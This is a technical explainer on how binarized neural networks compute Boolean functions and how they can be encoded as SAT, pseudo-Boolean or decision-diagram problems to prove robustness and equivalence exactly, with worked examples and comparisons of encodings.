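# Binarized neural networks as Boolean formulas and decision diagrams: exact explanation and verification

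## Why a binarized network is a Boolean function

A binarized neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights and activations take only two values, usually written −1 and +1. Each weight and activation therefore fits in one bit, whereas an ordinary network uses a 32-bit floating-point number. If the inputs are also bits, the network maps a string of bits to a label. With two possible labels, the network is a Boolean function, and with more labels there is one Boolean function per label ("is this digit a 7?"). Logicians and circuit designers have spent decades building programs that prove properties of Boolean functions. Applied to a BNN, these programs can prove that no small change to an image alters the network's output, count the inputs on which the network fails, or find a minimal set of pixels that forces a decision.

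### Why engineers binarize networks

In *Binarized Neural Networks*, Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) originally binarized networks to run them on low-power devices, not to prove things about them. Storing each weight in one bit instead of 32 cuts the memory for weights by a factor of 32. It also cuts memory accesses by the same factor, which saves energy because fetching a number typically uses more energy than computing with it.

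Binarization also removes multiplication. The product of two numbers from {−1, +1} is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, which is what a logic gate called XNOR computes. A neuron's weighted sum then needs only XNOR gates and a count of the ones they output, called a popcount. On a reprogrammable chip, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier takes about 200 times as much circuitry as an XNOR gate. On a graphics card, Courbariaux and colleagues packed 32 bits into each register and ran a digit-recognition network 7 times faster than with an unoptimized program, at the same accuracy. The choice of baseline makes this speed-up look somewhat larger. On a bare matrix multiplication, their binary program was 23 times faster than the unoptimized one but only 3.4 times faster than cuBLAS, Nvidia's tuned library. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues,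 2020) cites a speed-up of up to 58 times from other work.

Most designers of BNNs still target small devices. Nguyen and Guicquero (2025), in *End-to-end fully-binarized network design*, target always-on image sensors and fit a whole model into less than one megabit. Harary, Sharoni and colleagues (2026), in *PiC-BNN*, built a chip that classifies 560,000 digit images per second on 0.8 milliwatts. Binarizing a network usually sacrifices some accuracy.

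### Blocks, and what happens to the real numbers

Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, describe a BNN as a chain of internal blocks followed by an output block. Each internal block takes a vector of −1s and +1s and returns another. For a single neuron with input vector x, the block performs three steps:

1. A linear layer multiplies each input by a weight of −1 or +1, adds up the products, and adds a bias: s = a·x + b.
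2. Batch normalization shifts and rescales the sum: z = α(s − μ)/σ + γ. Here μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation measured during training, and α and γ are learned constants.
3. The sign function returns +1 if z ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise.

The output block has a linear layer that scores each class, followed by an argmax that picks the class with the largest score. Two classes can tie, so the definition needs a tie-breaking rule. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) picks the tied class that comes first in the list.

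The neuron computes a Boolean function even though the bias and the four constants in step 2 are real numbers. The sign function depends only on whether z reaches zero, and the sum a·x is an integer because every term is −1 or +1. The neuron therefore only compares an integer with a fixed threshold, which we can compute from the constants in advance and round.

Narodytska and colleagues give a small example of a neuron with two inputs, weights +1 and −1, bias −0.5, and constants α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. The condition z ≥ 0 simplifies to approximately x1 − x2 ≥ −1.27. Since x1 − x2 can only be −2, 0 or 2, the neuron outputs +1 unless x1 is −1 and x2 is +1. Despite its five real-valued parameters, the neuron therefore computes "x1 or not x2". If α is negative, the inequality reverses, but the same argument applies. The chip of Harary and colleagues does the same thing in hardware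 by storing the normalization constant as extra memory cells in the neuron's row. For example, a constant of +12 becomes twelve cells that always match.

Every neuron therefore checks whether at least k of its literals are true, where a literal is a Boolean variable or its negation. An input with weight +1 contributes the variable itself, and an input with weight −1 contributes its negation. Since each layer passes bits to the next, the whole network is a composition of Boolean functions, which is also a Boolean function.

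### Training with a borrowed gradient

Training normally uses the gradient to find small weight changes that lower the error. In a BNN, a small change usually flips no sign, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The standard remedy is the straight-through estimator, which uses the sign function to compute the output but replaces it with a function that has a useful slope when passing the error backward. Courbariaux and colleagues pass the gradient through unchanged where the sign function's input lies between −1 and +1, and block it elsewhere. They also keep a real-valued copy of every weight, clipped to the same range, in which small updates accumulate until the sign flips.

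Researchers only partly understand why the straight-through estimator works. *Beyond Discreteness* (Jeong, Xin and Yin, 2025) proved that it finds the right binary weights in a two-layer network, given enough samples with normally distributed inputs. In the paper's experiments, it failed on other distributions until the data were normalized. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) still describes the theory as limited. One alternative is *BEP* (2025), a method that sends binary error signals backward through the layers. The choice of training method affects exact analysis only through the weights it produces, because the formula describes the network after training, when its weights are fixed and the real-valued copies are gone.

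### A network small enough to write out

Take three inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron, with no biases and no batch normalization:

- h1 = sign(x1 + x2 − x3)
- h2 = sign(−x1 + x2 + x3)
- y = sign(h1 + h2)

All values are −1 or +1, and sign(0) = +1. We can read the network as logic by replacing −1 with 0 (false) and +1 with 1 (true). Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out that the two notations are interchangeable because a linear transformation converts one to the other.

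The sum inside h1 has three terms, each −1 or +1, so it is positive exactly when at least two of them are +1. So h1 means "at least 2 of x1, x2, not-x3", and likewise h2 means "at least 2 of not-x1, x2, x3". The sum inside y has two terms and can be −2, 0 or 2. Zero counts as +1, so y means "at least 1 of h1, h2". The table gives the inputs and neurons as 0 and 1, but the sum h1 + h2 in the −1/+1 notation.

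| x1 | x2 | x3 | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The output is true on 6 of the 8 inputs. It is false only when x2 is false and x1 and x3 are equal, so y = x2 OR (x1 XOR x3), where XOR means "exactly one of the two". This formula describes the network completely, though it is not obvious from the weights.

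Four of the eight rows have a sum of zero. If sign(0) were defined as −1, the output neuron would require both h1 and h2, and y would be true on two inputs instead of six. Ties are common when the terms are all −1 or +1, and an encoding that treats them differently from the running code describes a different network.

### Two ways to ask questions

A truth table for n inputs has 2^n rows. Most of this research uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose images have 784 pixels each. Even if every pixel is either black or white, there are about 10^236 possible images. The table would be too large to write out, so researchers work with more compact descriptions of the same function.

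One way to write a Boolean function is as a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A clause is a set of literals joined by "or", and a CNF formula is a set of clauses joined by "and". The example's function needs two clauses, (x1 or x2 or x3) and (not-x1 or x2 or not-x3), each of which rules out one of the two rows where the function is false. A SAT solver takes a CNF formula and either finds an assignment of truth values that makes it true or proves that none exists. To prove a claim about a network, we give the solver the network and the claim's negation. Given the example and the condition "x2 is true and y is false", the solver will report that no assignment works, which proves that y is true whenever x2 is true. The problem is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, but *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard,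 2020) notes that good heuristics let solvers handle formulas of industrial size.

Model counting computes how many assignments satisfy a formula; for the example, the count is 6. Zhang and colleagues argue that, for robustness, it is often better to ask how many slightly altered inputs fool the network than whether any do. At least one almost surely exists, so confirming that is not very informative, but knowing the number is.

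The other description is an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), a graph that tests the input variables in a fixed order and ends in 0 or 1. Building an OBDD can take a great deal of computation. Once it exists, though, a program can count the inputs that lead to 1, or find the distance from a given input to the nearest one with the opposite answer, in time proportional to the size of the diagram. Translating a function once into a form that makes many later questions quick to answer is called knowledge compilation.

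*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) uses complexity classes to describe the trade-off between SAT solving and compiling a network into a decision diagram. A SAT solver can check whether a network is robust at one particular input. Computing a network's average robustness over all inputs is at least as hard as any problem in PP, a class of counting problems that contains all of NP. Solvers can therefore handle larger networks, while compiled diagrams can answer more kinds of question about networks small enough to compile. Someone with a single yes-or-no question about a big network has little reason to compile it. Approximate model counters, which estimate the count with a stated margin of error, fall between the two approaches.

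### What "exact" covers

Narodytska and colleagues call their encoding exact because it approximates nothing in the network. A property holds for the formula if and only if it holds for the network on every input in the stated domain. Jia and Rinard call a verifier exact if it is both sound and complete, meaning that its proofs are correct and that, given enough time, it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. Many faster tools are incomplete because they analyze a simplified version of the network that allows more behaviour than the real one, and they return no verdict on some inputs.

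Exact verifiers also exist for floating-point networks, but to keep the computation manageable they do not faithfully model the rounding that the deployed program performs. Jia and Rinard cite work that used this discrepancy to construct adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to change the answer) for networks that an exact verifier had verified as robust. A BNN mostly avoids the problem because its hidden layers add whole numbers, which introduces no rounding error. The real numbers are in the thresholds, which are fixed before any input arrives. However, if the deployed code evaluates batch normalization in floating point at run time, and a threshold falls almost exactly on a value the sum can take, the code and the formula could in principle disagree about that case. Computing the thresholds once and using them in both places prevents this.

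The encoding is exact only for the network it encodes. Zhang and colleagues cite findings that a network can lose properties when it is quantized, so a proof about the BNN does not transfer to the floating-point model it came from, or vice versa. A faulty solver can also give wrong results even when the encoding is exact. Yang and colleagues built a pipeline in which a separate program checks the solver's proofs, and in the process they found a bug in their own solver.

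### Strict BNNs and their relatives

Not every network called binarized maps bits to bits. Harary and colleagues consider the definition of a BNN "somewhat ambiguous" because designers routinely keep some layers in full precision to protect accuracy. Amir and colleagues call a network strictly binarized if it consists only of binary blocks, apart from the output layer, and partially binarized if it also contains other kinds of layer. Only strictly binarized networks translate readily into a SAT formula.

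The input is the most common exception. Nguyen and Guicquero remark that most work on BNNs binarizes weights and activations but leaves the input data alone. Courbariaux and colleagues, for instance, feed 8-bit pixels into the first layer and treat each pixel as eight bits worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128. That first layer still computes a Boolean function of the bits, but a neuron in it now weighs its literals unequally and is no longer a plain "at least k" statement. Researchers who want exact proofs have dealt with this in different ways:

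- Narodytska and colleagues put an extra normalization and sign step in front of the network, which turns grey-scale pixels into single bits and cost them less than one percentage point of accuracy.
- Jia and Rinard round each pixel to a coarse grid and represent its level by a row of bits, of which the first few are 1 and the rest 0. This "thermometer" code keeps more of the image, and every bit in it counts equally.

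Jia and Rinard also allow zero weights. A zero weight removes its input from the neuron's list, so these sparse networks are still Boolean functions.

Shi and colleagues use networks whose inputs and neuron outputs are 0 or 1 but whose weights are real numbers. They train each network with smooth activations, then replace these with step functions. The resulting network also computes a Boolean function, sometimes the same one as a binarized network. Their example neuron fires when 1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52. Checking all eight input combinations shows that it fires exactly when at least two of A, B, and not-C are true, which is the same function as h1 with different variable names.

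With many inputs, real-weighted and binarized neurons differ in how large their decision diagrams can get. For a neuron with real weights, the general bound on the diagram's size grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and compiling the neuron is NP-hard. Zhang and colleagues show that the diagram grows at most quadratically when all the weights are −1 or +1. The methods of Shi and colleagues apply to strict BNNs with binary inputs, which are a special case of the networks they study. Hardness results for a single real-weighted neuron do not carry over to BNNs in the same way, and encodings that rely on counting equal literals do not work directly on real weights.

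## Turning neurons into constraints and clauses

A trained neuron consists of a list of signs and five real numbers, but a SAT solver accepts only clauses. The translation takes two steps. The first folds the real numbers into one whole-number threshold k, which turns the neuron into a reified cardinality constraint: "y is true exactly when at least k of these literals are true". "Cardinality" means that the constraint counts true literals, and "reified" means that its truth value is itself a variable, y, which the next layer takes as an input. The second step expresses the count in clauses. The first step takes little computation and has one correct result, but the second can be done in many ways. For a neuron with 784 inputs, one well-known translation needs about 200 times as many extra variables as another.

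### From five real numbers to one threshold

In the notation of the previous section, a neuron with n inputs outputs +1 when z = α(a·x + b − μ)/σ + γ is at least 0. The deviation σ is positive, so if α is positive too, this condition is equivalent to a·x ≥ T, where T = μ − b − γσ/α.

Each −1/+1 input can be written as x = 2u − 1, where the bit u is 0 or 1. An input with weight +1 contributes 2u − 1 to the sum, and one with weight −1 contributes 1 − 2u, which equals 2(1 − u) − 1. Both contributions have the form 2l − 1, where the literal l is u for a positive weight and not-u for a negative one. If L of the n literals are true, then a·x = 2L − n, and the condition becomes L ≥ (n + T)/2. Since L is a whole number, the right-hand side can be rounded up without changing the condition.

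Zhang and colleagues set out all the cases, which depend on the sign of α:

| Scale α | The neuron is true when | Threshold k |
|---|---|---|
| α > 0 | at least k literals are true | (n + T)/2, rounded up |
| α = 0 and γ ≥ 0 | always | none |
| α = 0 and γ < 0 | never | none |
| α < 0 | at least k literals are false | (n − T)/2, rounded up |

A threshold of zero or less also means "always", and a threshold above n means "never".

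For the two-input neuron of the previous section, T is about −1.27, so (2 − 1.27)/2 is about 0.37. This rounds up to 1, so the constraint is "at least 1 of x1, not-x2". *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) works through a neuron with three positive weights, b = −2, α = 0.8, μ = −0.37, σ = 1 and γ = 2. Its T is −0.87, and (3 − 0.87)/2 = 1.065 rounds up to 2, so the constraint is "at least 2 of x1, x2, x3".

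Negative scales are easy to get wrong. If α in the two-input neuron changes from 0.12 to −0.12, T rises to about 2.07. The threshold becomes (2 − 2.07)/2, which rounds up to 0, so the neuron is always true. A direct calculation agrees, but narrowly, since z is only 0.004 at the largest possible sum. The rule that Narodytska and colleagues print for negative α rounds T down but keeps the "≥" sign. For this neuron it would give "x1 and not-x2", which is true on only one of the four inputs. This may be a slip in the text only. Both Zhang and colleagues and Jia and Rinard correctly reverse the comparison.

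Jia and Rinard avoid the substitution by using activations of 0 and 1. The weighted sum is then the number of true literals minus the number of negative weights, with no halving needed. Their choice also suits convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across an image and usually pad its border with zeros. The padding can be read as "false", whereas the −1/+1 notation does not allow zeros.

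The formula for a whole network joins the constraints of all its neurons with "and". The running example has three constraints, one each for h1 ("at least 2 of x1, x2, not-x3"), h2 and y.

### Counting with clauses

We could write "at least k of n" without any extra variables. Any n − k + 1 of the literals must include a true one, so each group of that size gives a clause. For h1 = true, this produces (x1 or x2), (x1 or not-x3) and (x2 or not-x3). But with 784 literals and a threshold of 392, there are about 10^234 such groups.

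Practical encodings therefore add auxiliary variables that hold intermediate results. Narodytska and colleagues use the sequential counter, which comes from Sinz, in *Towards an Optimal CNF Encoding of Boolean Cardinality Constraints*. It goes through the literals l1, …, ln in order and keeps a running total. The variable r(i, j) means "at least j of the first i literals are true". For i from 2 to n and j from 2 to k, the rules are:

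- r(1, 1) ⇔ l1, and r(1, j) is false
- r(i, 1) ⇔ li or r(i−1, 1)
- r(i, j) ⇔ (li and r(i−1, j−1)) or r(i−1, j)

In the last rule, the first i literals include j true ones if the earlier literals already did, or if they included j − 1 and the new literal is true. The neuron's output is r(n, k). For h1, with literals x1, x2, not-x3 and k = 2, the counter is:

- r(1, 1) ⇔ x1
- r(1, 2) is false
- r(2, 1) ⇔ x2 or r(1, 1)
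- r(2, 2) ⇔ (x2 and r(1, 1)) or r(1, 2)
- r(3, 1) ⇔ not-x3 or r(2, 1)
- r(3, 2) ⇔ (not-x3 and r(2, 1)) or r(2, 2)
- h1 ⇔ r(3, 2)

For the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 0, the variables r(1, 1) and r(2, 1) are true and r(2, 2) is false. Since not-x3 is true, r(3, 2) is true and h1 = 1, as in the truth table in the previous section.

Each equivalence of the last kind takes four clauses. The one for r(3, 2) becomes:

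- not-r(2, 2) or r(3, 2)
- x3 or not-r(2, 1) or r(3, 2)
- not-r(3, 2) or r(2, 2) or not-x3
- not-r(3, 2) or r(2, 2) or r(2, 1)

The first two make r(3, 2) true when it should be, and the other two keep it false otherwise.

The counter needs n × k auxiliary variables, six in this case. One neuron with 784 inputs and threshold 392 needs 307,328 of them and about 1.2 million clauses. A threshold of half the inputs is the worst case, because "at least k are true" is the same as "fewer than n − k + 1 are false", so an encoder can use the smaller of k and n − k + 1. Any neuron without bias or normalization has this threshold.

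### Smaller circuits and what they give up

Adding up bits in binary, as a computer normally would, is far more compact. Sinz gives an encoding of this kind for a cardinality constraint over n literals, with 2n auxiliary variables and 7n clauses. For 784 literals, that is 1,568 variables and 5,488 clauses. He also proves that the number of clauses must grow at least linearly with n in any encoding. However, the binary encoding weakens unit propagation, the solver's most basic inference, which makes the last literal of a clause true when all the others are false.

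The sequential counter supports this inference well. Suppose the solver has set h1 to true and x1 to false. At least two of x1, x2 and not-x3 must be true, so x2 must be true and x3 false. Unit propagation finds this without any guessing:

1. r(1, 1) and r(1, 2) are false, so r(2, 2) is false.
2. r(3, 2) is true and r(2, 2) is false, so the last two clauses above make not-x3 and r(2, 1) true.
3. r(2, 1) is true and r(1, 1) is false, so x2 is true.

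When the total is written in binary, a solver often cannot draw such conclusions, because the digits of a partly known sum can stay undetermined until nearly every input has a value. The solver then has to guess and backtrack.

Cardinality networks are a compromise. In *Cardinality Networks and their Applications*, Asín, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues start from a circuit that sorts bits so that the true ones come first. The k-th output is then true exactly when at least k inputs are true. The circuit's basic part, a comparator, takes two bits and outputs their "or" followed by their "and". Larger circuits combine comparators in the pattern of merge sort. Since nothing after the k-th position matters, a cardinality network omits the gates that would sort the rest. The encoding keeps the strong propagation. For "at most k", once k variables are true, unit propagation sets all the others to false.

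A cardinality network's variables and clauses grow in number as n·log²k. Baluta and colleagues treat the logarithmic factor as a constant and describe their encoding as linear in the size of the network. This slightly understates the growth, because a threshold k near n/2 increases with the size of the layer. Their encoder still took at most a minute per network. The largest formulas they could handle had about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses, for networks with at most 400 hidden neurons and 100-pixel images.

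| Encoding of one neuron | Auxiliary variables | With n = 784, k = 392 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential counter | n·k | 307,328 |
| Cardinality network | order of n·log²k | about 58,000 times a constant |
| Binary counter | 2n | 1,568 |
| Pair of inequalities | none | 0 |

Size alone does not determine which encoding is best. Wynn (2018), in *A comparison of encodings for cardinality constraints in a SAT solver*, notes that earlier studies disagree. In Wynn's tests on combinatorial problems, the sequential counter was faster than both a tree-based and a sorting-based encoding. Jia and Rinard likewise saw no consistent advantage for cardinality networks on their BNNs, whose thresholds were so low that n·k was already small.

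Auxiliary variables also cause trouble when the task is to count inputs rather than check whether one exists. Wynn points out that all three encodings allow several settings of the auxiliary variables, sometimes a very large number, for one setting of the original ones. Baluta and colleagues give the example of "at least 2 of x1, x3", whose only solution sets both variables to true. Encoded as a comparator with its second output set to true, the constraint has two solutions because the clauses leave the first output free, so a naive count would double the answer.

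They therefore count only distinct settings of the original variables, which is called projected counting. For the count to be correct, the encoding must be what they call equi-witnessable, meaning that every solution of the original constraint extends to a solution of the encoded formula, and every solution of the encoded formula, restricted to the original variables, solves the original constraint. They prove that cardinality networks have this property and that joining formulas with "and" preserves it, so the encoding of the whole neural network has it too. Narodytska and colleagues write their counter with full equivalences, so the inputs determine every r(i, j) and the problem does not arise.

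### Keeping the constraint whole

The alternative is not to use clauses for the count at all. Pseudo-Boolean solvers accept linear inequalities in which a literal may have an integer coefficient. Jia and Rinard show that two such inequalities capture a neuron with output y:

- l1 + … + ln + k·(not-y) ≥ k
- l1 + … + ln ≤ k − 1 + (n − k + 1)·y

If y is true, the first inequality requires at least k literals to be true, and the second has no effect because it only limits the count to n. If y is false, the first has no effect and the second allows at most k − 1 true literals. For h1, the inequalities are x1 + x2 + not-x3 + 2·(not-h1) ≥ 2 and x1 + x2 + not-x3 ≤ 1 + 2·h1. Jia and Rinard knew of no earlier use of this encoding for BNNs, and included it mainly for comparison.

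Their own solver extends a SAT solver to handle the reified constraint directly. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, do the same with a more recent solver. In their input format, a neuron is a single line listing its literals, its threshold k and its output variable. The solver counts each neuron's true and undecided literals. If at least k literals are true, the output must be true. If the true and undecided literals together number fewer than k, the output must be false. When the output is already known, similar rules fix the remaining literals. These rules give the same inferences as the sequential counter without its n × k variables. The aim is to keep the formula small, since Yang and colleagues remark that clause encodings easily reach millions of variables for networks with only a few hundred neurons.

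Checking a BNN against a specification is NP-complete, whichever encoding is used. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* by translating in the opposite direction, from formulas to networks. They turn each three-literal clause of an arbitrary formula into a neuron that outputs −1 exactly when the clause is true. A general method for verifying even single-layer BNNs would therefore solve every SAT problem.

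### Sharing counts between neurons

The encodings above treat each neuron separately. Cheng and colleagues look for a smaller encoding by considering a whole layer together. They describe the network as a digital circuit in which each neuron compares its inputs with its weights, counts the matches and checks whether the count reaches half the number of inputs. Their network has no batch normalization, and its bias is an extra input fixed at +1. They connect this circuit to a second one that checks for the forbidden behaviour, then use standard chip-design software to turn the combined circuit into clauses.

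The neurons of a fully connected layer all read the same inputs. Where two of them also have the same weights, they count the same thing, and one counting circuit can serve both. Here is a layer with six inputs and three neurons, adapted from their example:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| Neuron 2 | + | − | − | − | − | + |
| Neuron 3 | − | − | + | − | − | + |

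Neurons 2 and 3 have the same weights for inputs 1, 3, 4 and 5, so counting those inputs once instead of twice saves four units of work. Neurons 1 and 2 have the same weights for inputs 0, 2 and 3, but neuron 2's weight for input 3 is already part of a shared count, so this pair can share only inputs 0 and 2, which saves two more units. In general, when a group of neurons has the same weights for a set of inputs, the saving is the number of inputs times one less than the number of neurons. Cheng and colleagues call such a group a factoring.

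Factoring is worthwhile because the weights are binary. Two neurons with unrelated binary weights have the same weight on about half their inputs by chance, whereas two real-valued weights are hardly ever equal. But Cheng and colleagues prove that finding even the single largest factoring is NP-hard, and that there is probably no efficient way to get arbitrarily close to the optimum. They therefore use a greedy search. For each neuron, it takes the best factoring that includes one of the neuron's unused weights, then marks the weights in that factoring as used. For large layers, they cut the weight matrix into regions and search them in parallel.

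Factoring shortened solving time in most of the tests by Cheng and colleagues. On their largest network, with 2,352 inputs, the solver ran out of memory without factoring. Replacing the counters with sorting networks did not help. Cheng and colleagues consider their method complementary to that of Narodytska and colleagues, who optimize the encoding inside a single neuron.

### The output layer

Class i beats class j when its score is at least as high, which means (ai − aj)·x ≥ bj − bi. Inputs that have the same weight in both classes cancel, and each remaining input has a coefficient of +2 or −2. If m inputs remain and L of the corresponding literals are true, the left-hand side equals 2(2L − m). The comparison is therefore another cardinality constraint, L ≥ ⌈m/2 + (bj − bi)/4⌉.

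In an example by Narodytska and colleagues, the score for class 1 is x1 − x2 − 0.5 and the score for class 2 is −x1 + x2 + 0.2. Both inputs have different weights in the two scores, so m = 2, and the threshold 1 + 0.7/4 = 1.175 rounds up to 2. The network picks class 1 only if x1 and not-x2 are both true.

Zhang and colleagues use one constraint for each ordered pair of classes, which makes 90 for ten digits. A class wins if all nine of its comparisons hold. Ties go to the class listed first, so a class must strictly beat every earlier class but only needs to tie with later ones. For the strict comparisons, they add 1 to the threshold whenever it is a whole number before rounding.

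Narodytska and colleagues assume that no two scores are equal. On a tied input, their formulas would require two different labels at once. No assignment can satisfy that, so the search would skip the input without warning. Jia and Rinard count an attack as successful only if a wrong class scores strictly higher than the right one. If the deployed code breaks a tie in favour of the wrong class, their formula does not count this as an error. Exact ties should be rare with real-valued biases, but they are common with whole-number biases or none.

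Jia and Rinard also keep batch normalization in the last layer. If each class had its own scale, subtracting two scores would leave literals with unequal real-valued weights, and the comparison would no longer be a plain count. They therefore make all classes share one scale. This did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, where a small network reached 55.22% with the shared scale and 54.74% with separate ones. Dropping the last normalization lowered accuracy to 52.04%.

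### Inputs with more than two levels

If the inputs are bits, the set of inputs under study is easy to describe. Zhang and colleagues note that "differs from a given input in at most r positions" is a cardinality constraint. For the input (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and r = 2, the constraint is "at least 3 of x1, x2, x3, not-x4 and not-x5 are true".

Grey-scale pixels are harder to encode. An 8-bit pixel has 256 levels, which 255 equally weighted bits can represent without loss. A 784-pixel image would then have about 200,000 literals, and a sequential counter for one first-layer neuron could need up to 20 billion variables. Jia and Rinard's thermometer code is practical because it uses few levels and encodes only those that matter for the question.

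They round each pixel to a multiple of a step size. To cover all images within a distance ε of a given one, they work out which levels each pixel can reach and introduce one bit for each level above the lowest. A pixel that can reach levels 2 to 5 gets three bits, where 000 stands for level 2, 100 for level 3, 110 for level 4 and 111 for level 5. Extra clauses rule out patterns such as 010, so each level has exactly one code. The first layer then counts these bits like any others, with its threshold adjusted for the lowest level and the step size.

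The step size affects how many bits each pixel needs. For MNIST digits with brightness between 0 and 1, Jia and Rinard set it to 0.61, slightly more than twice the largest ε they test, 0.3. A change of up to 0.3 in either direction can then cross at most one rounding boundary, so a pixel can reach at most two levels and needs at most one bit. This step leaves only three shades of grey in the network's input. For CIFAR10 the step is 0.064, again just over twice the largest ε. Jia and Rinard tried a few step sizes and report no noticeable effect on test accuracy.

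Other groups simplify the data further. Cheng and colleagues represent each MNIST pixel with one bit and each pixel of their traffic sign images with three. Baluta and colleagues shrink the MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 10 × 10 pixels before binarizing them.

### Where the formula and the deployed network can differ

Yang and colleagues define a neuron with a whole-number bias and no normalization layer, so their networks contain no floating-point arithmetic. By contrast, a program that evaluates batch normalization at run time can produce a different output from the formula if T falls almost exactly on a possible sum.

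Rounding can change the function a neuron computes, as in a neuron with two inputs, both with weight +1, and b = 0.3, μ = 0.2, α = σ = 1 and γ = −0.1. In exact arithmetic, T = 0 and k = 1, so the neuron computes "x1 or x2". When the inputs differ, a·x = 0 and z = 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1, which is exactly zero. But a computer cannot store these decimals exactly, and in 64-bit arithmetic it gets about −3 × 10⁻¹⁷. The sign function then returns −1, so the deployed neuron computes "x1 and x2". In 32-bit arithmetic the error happens to be positive, so the neuron computes "x1 or x2".

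The possible sums are two apart, so most thresholds are well away from any of them. In the two-input example, T = −1.27 and the nearest possible sum is −2, a distance of 0.73. An encoder can measure this distance for every neuron and flag the few where it is too small. It must also use exactly the same constants as the program. For example, Jia and Rinard's normalization divides by the square root of the variance plus 0.00001, a small term that prevents division by zero. Leaving that term out of the encoding would shift every threshold slightly.

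Preprocessing before the encoded part of the network matters more in practice, because it affects every image. Jia and Rinard treat rounding as part of the network and encode every level that a pixel can reach, so their proofs cover the original grey-scale images. In contrast, a proof about all 10 × 10 black-and-white images within two flipped pixels of a given one does not directly cover small changes to the 28 × 28 original, since darkening the whole image slightly could flip many pixels at once. It covers those changes only if the encoded set includes every image that shrinking and binarizing the altered originals can produce.

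Counts carry over even less easily, because some black-and-white images correspond to far more grey-scale originals than others. Bit patterns that correspond to nothing would also distort a count. Baluta and colleagues stored a five-category race attribute from census data in three bits, which left three of the eight patterns without a meaning, so they had to add constraints to exclude them.

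## Proving robustness and equivalence with SAT solvers

To test a claim about a network, the user gives a solver the network's formula and the negation of the claim. Most queries also need a constraint that describes the allowed inputs. A solution is a counterexample, and a result of "unsatisfiable" means the claim holds for every allowed input.

### Writing a robustness query

In the running example, the input 110 (x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 0) gives the output 1. To find out whether flipping one bit can change the output, we give the solver five constraints:

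- h1 ⇔ at least 2 of x1, x2, not-x3
- h2 ⇔ at least 2 of not-x1, x2, x3
- y ⇔ at least 1 of h1, h2
- at least 2 of x1, x2, not-x3 (the input differs from 110 in at most one position)
- not-y

No assignment satisfies all five constraints, so 110 is safe against one flip. In the truth table, 010, 100 and 111 all give 1, which confirms this. For two flips, the fourth constraint weakens to "at least 1 of x1, x2, not-x3", and the inputs 000 and 101 now satisfy the query. Either counterexample can be confirmed by running the network on it.

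Researchers define robustness in slightly different ways. Narodytska and colleagues call a network robust at an image if no small change to the image leads to a label other than the true one. Yang and colleagues compare the output after the change with the network's original output. The definitions agree on images that the network classifies correctly. On a misclassified image, the network cannot be robust under the first definition because its label is already wrong, but it can be robust under the second if small changes don't alter its output.

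The measure of a "small" change varies too. Yang and colleagues count flipped bits. Narodytska and colleagues let every pixel change at once, each by at most ε, which mathematicians call a bound on the L∞ norm. For an image x with true label ℓ and a change τ, their query joins four conditions:

- −ε ≤ τi ≤ ε for every pixel i
- xi + τi lies between the lowest and highest valid brightness
- the network's output on x + τ is o
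- o ≠ ℓ

The last condition requires only that some other class score higher than ℓ, not a full ranking of the classes. Jia and Rinard write this directly as an "or" over the wrong classes.

### Equivalence and other properties

Two networks are equivalent if they give the same output on every valid input. The query uses the same input variables for both networks, gives each its own hidden variables, and adds the constraint o1 ≠ o2. Any solution gives an input on which the networks disagree. If we compared the running example with the variant whose output neuron treats a sum of zero as −1, the solver would return one of 001, 011, 100 and 110, the four inputs on which h1 and h2 differ.

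Narodytska and colleagues suggest using this query to check that a compressed network still computes the same function as the original, or whether the order of two preprocessing steps, such as blurring and rotating, ever affects the label. Their experiments cover only robustness, though. Equivalence on all valid inputs is a strict requirement, because most valid images look like noise and a single disagreement on noise makes two networks inequivalent. Restricting the query to realistic images would require a formula that defines which images look like digits, and no simple one exists.

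Narodytska and colleagues also write a query for universal perturbations, single changes that make the network misclassify many images. The query contains one copy of the network per image, all with the same perturbation τ, and a cardinality constraint on the number of copies that misclassify their image. Their formulas for single images average about 5 million clauses, so a query covering 200 images would need around a billion.

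Logical conditions that would be awkward for a numerical optimizer are often easy to add to a SAT formula. Jia and Rinard studied a pair of networks that rejects an image unless both assign it the same label. A successful attack must make both networks choose the same wrong label. With changes of up to 0.3 in pixel brightness (on a scale from 0 to 1), such an attack existed for 17% of MNIST test images, compared with 34% and 22% for the two networks separately. The solver took an average of 3 milliseconds per image.

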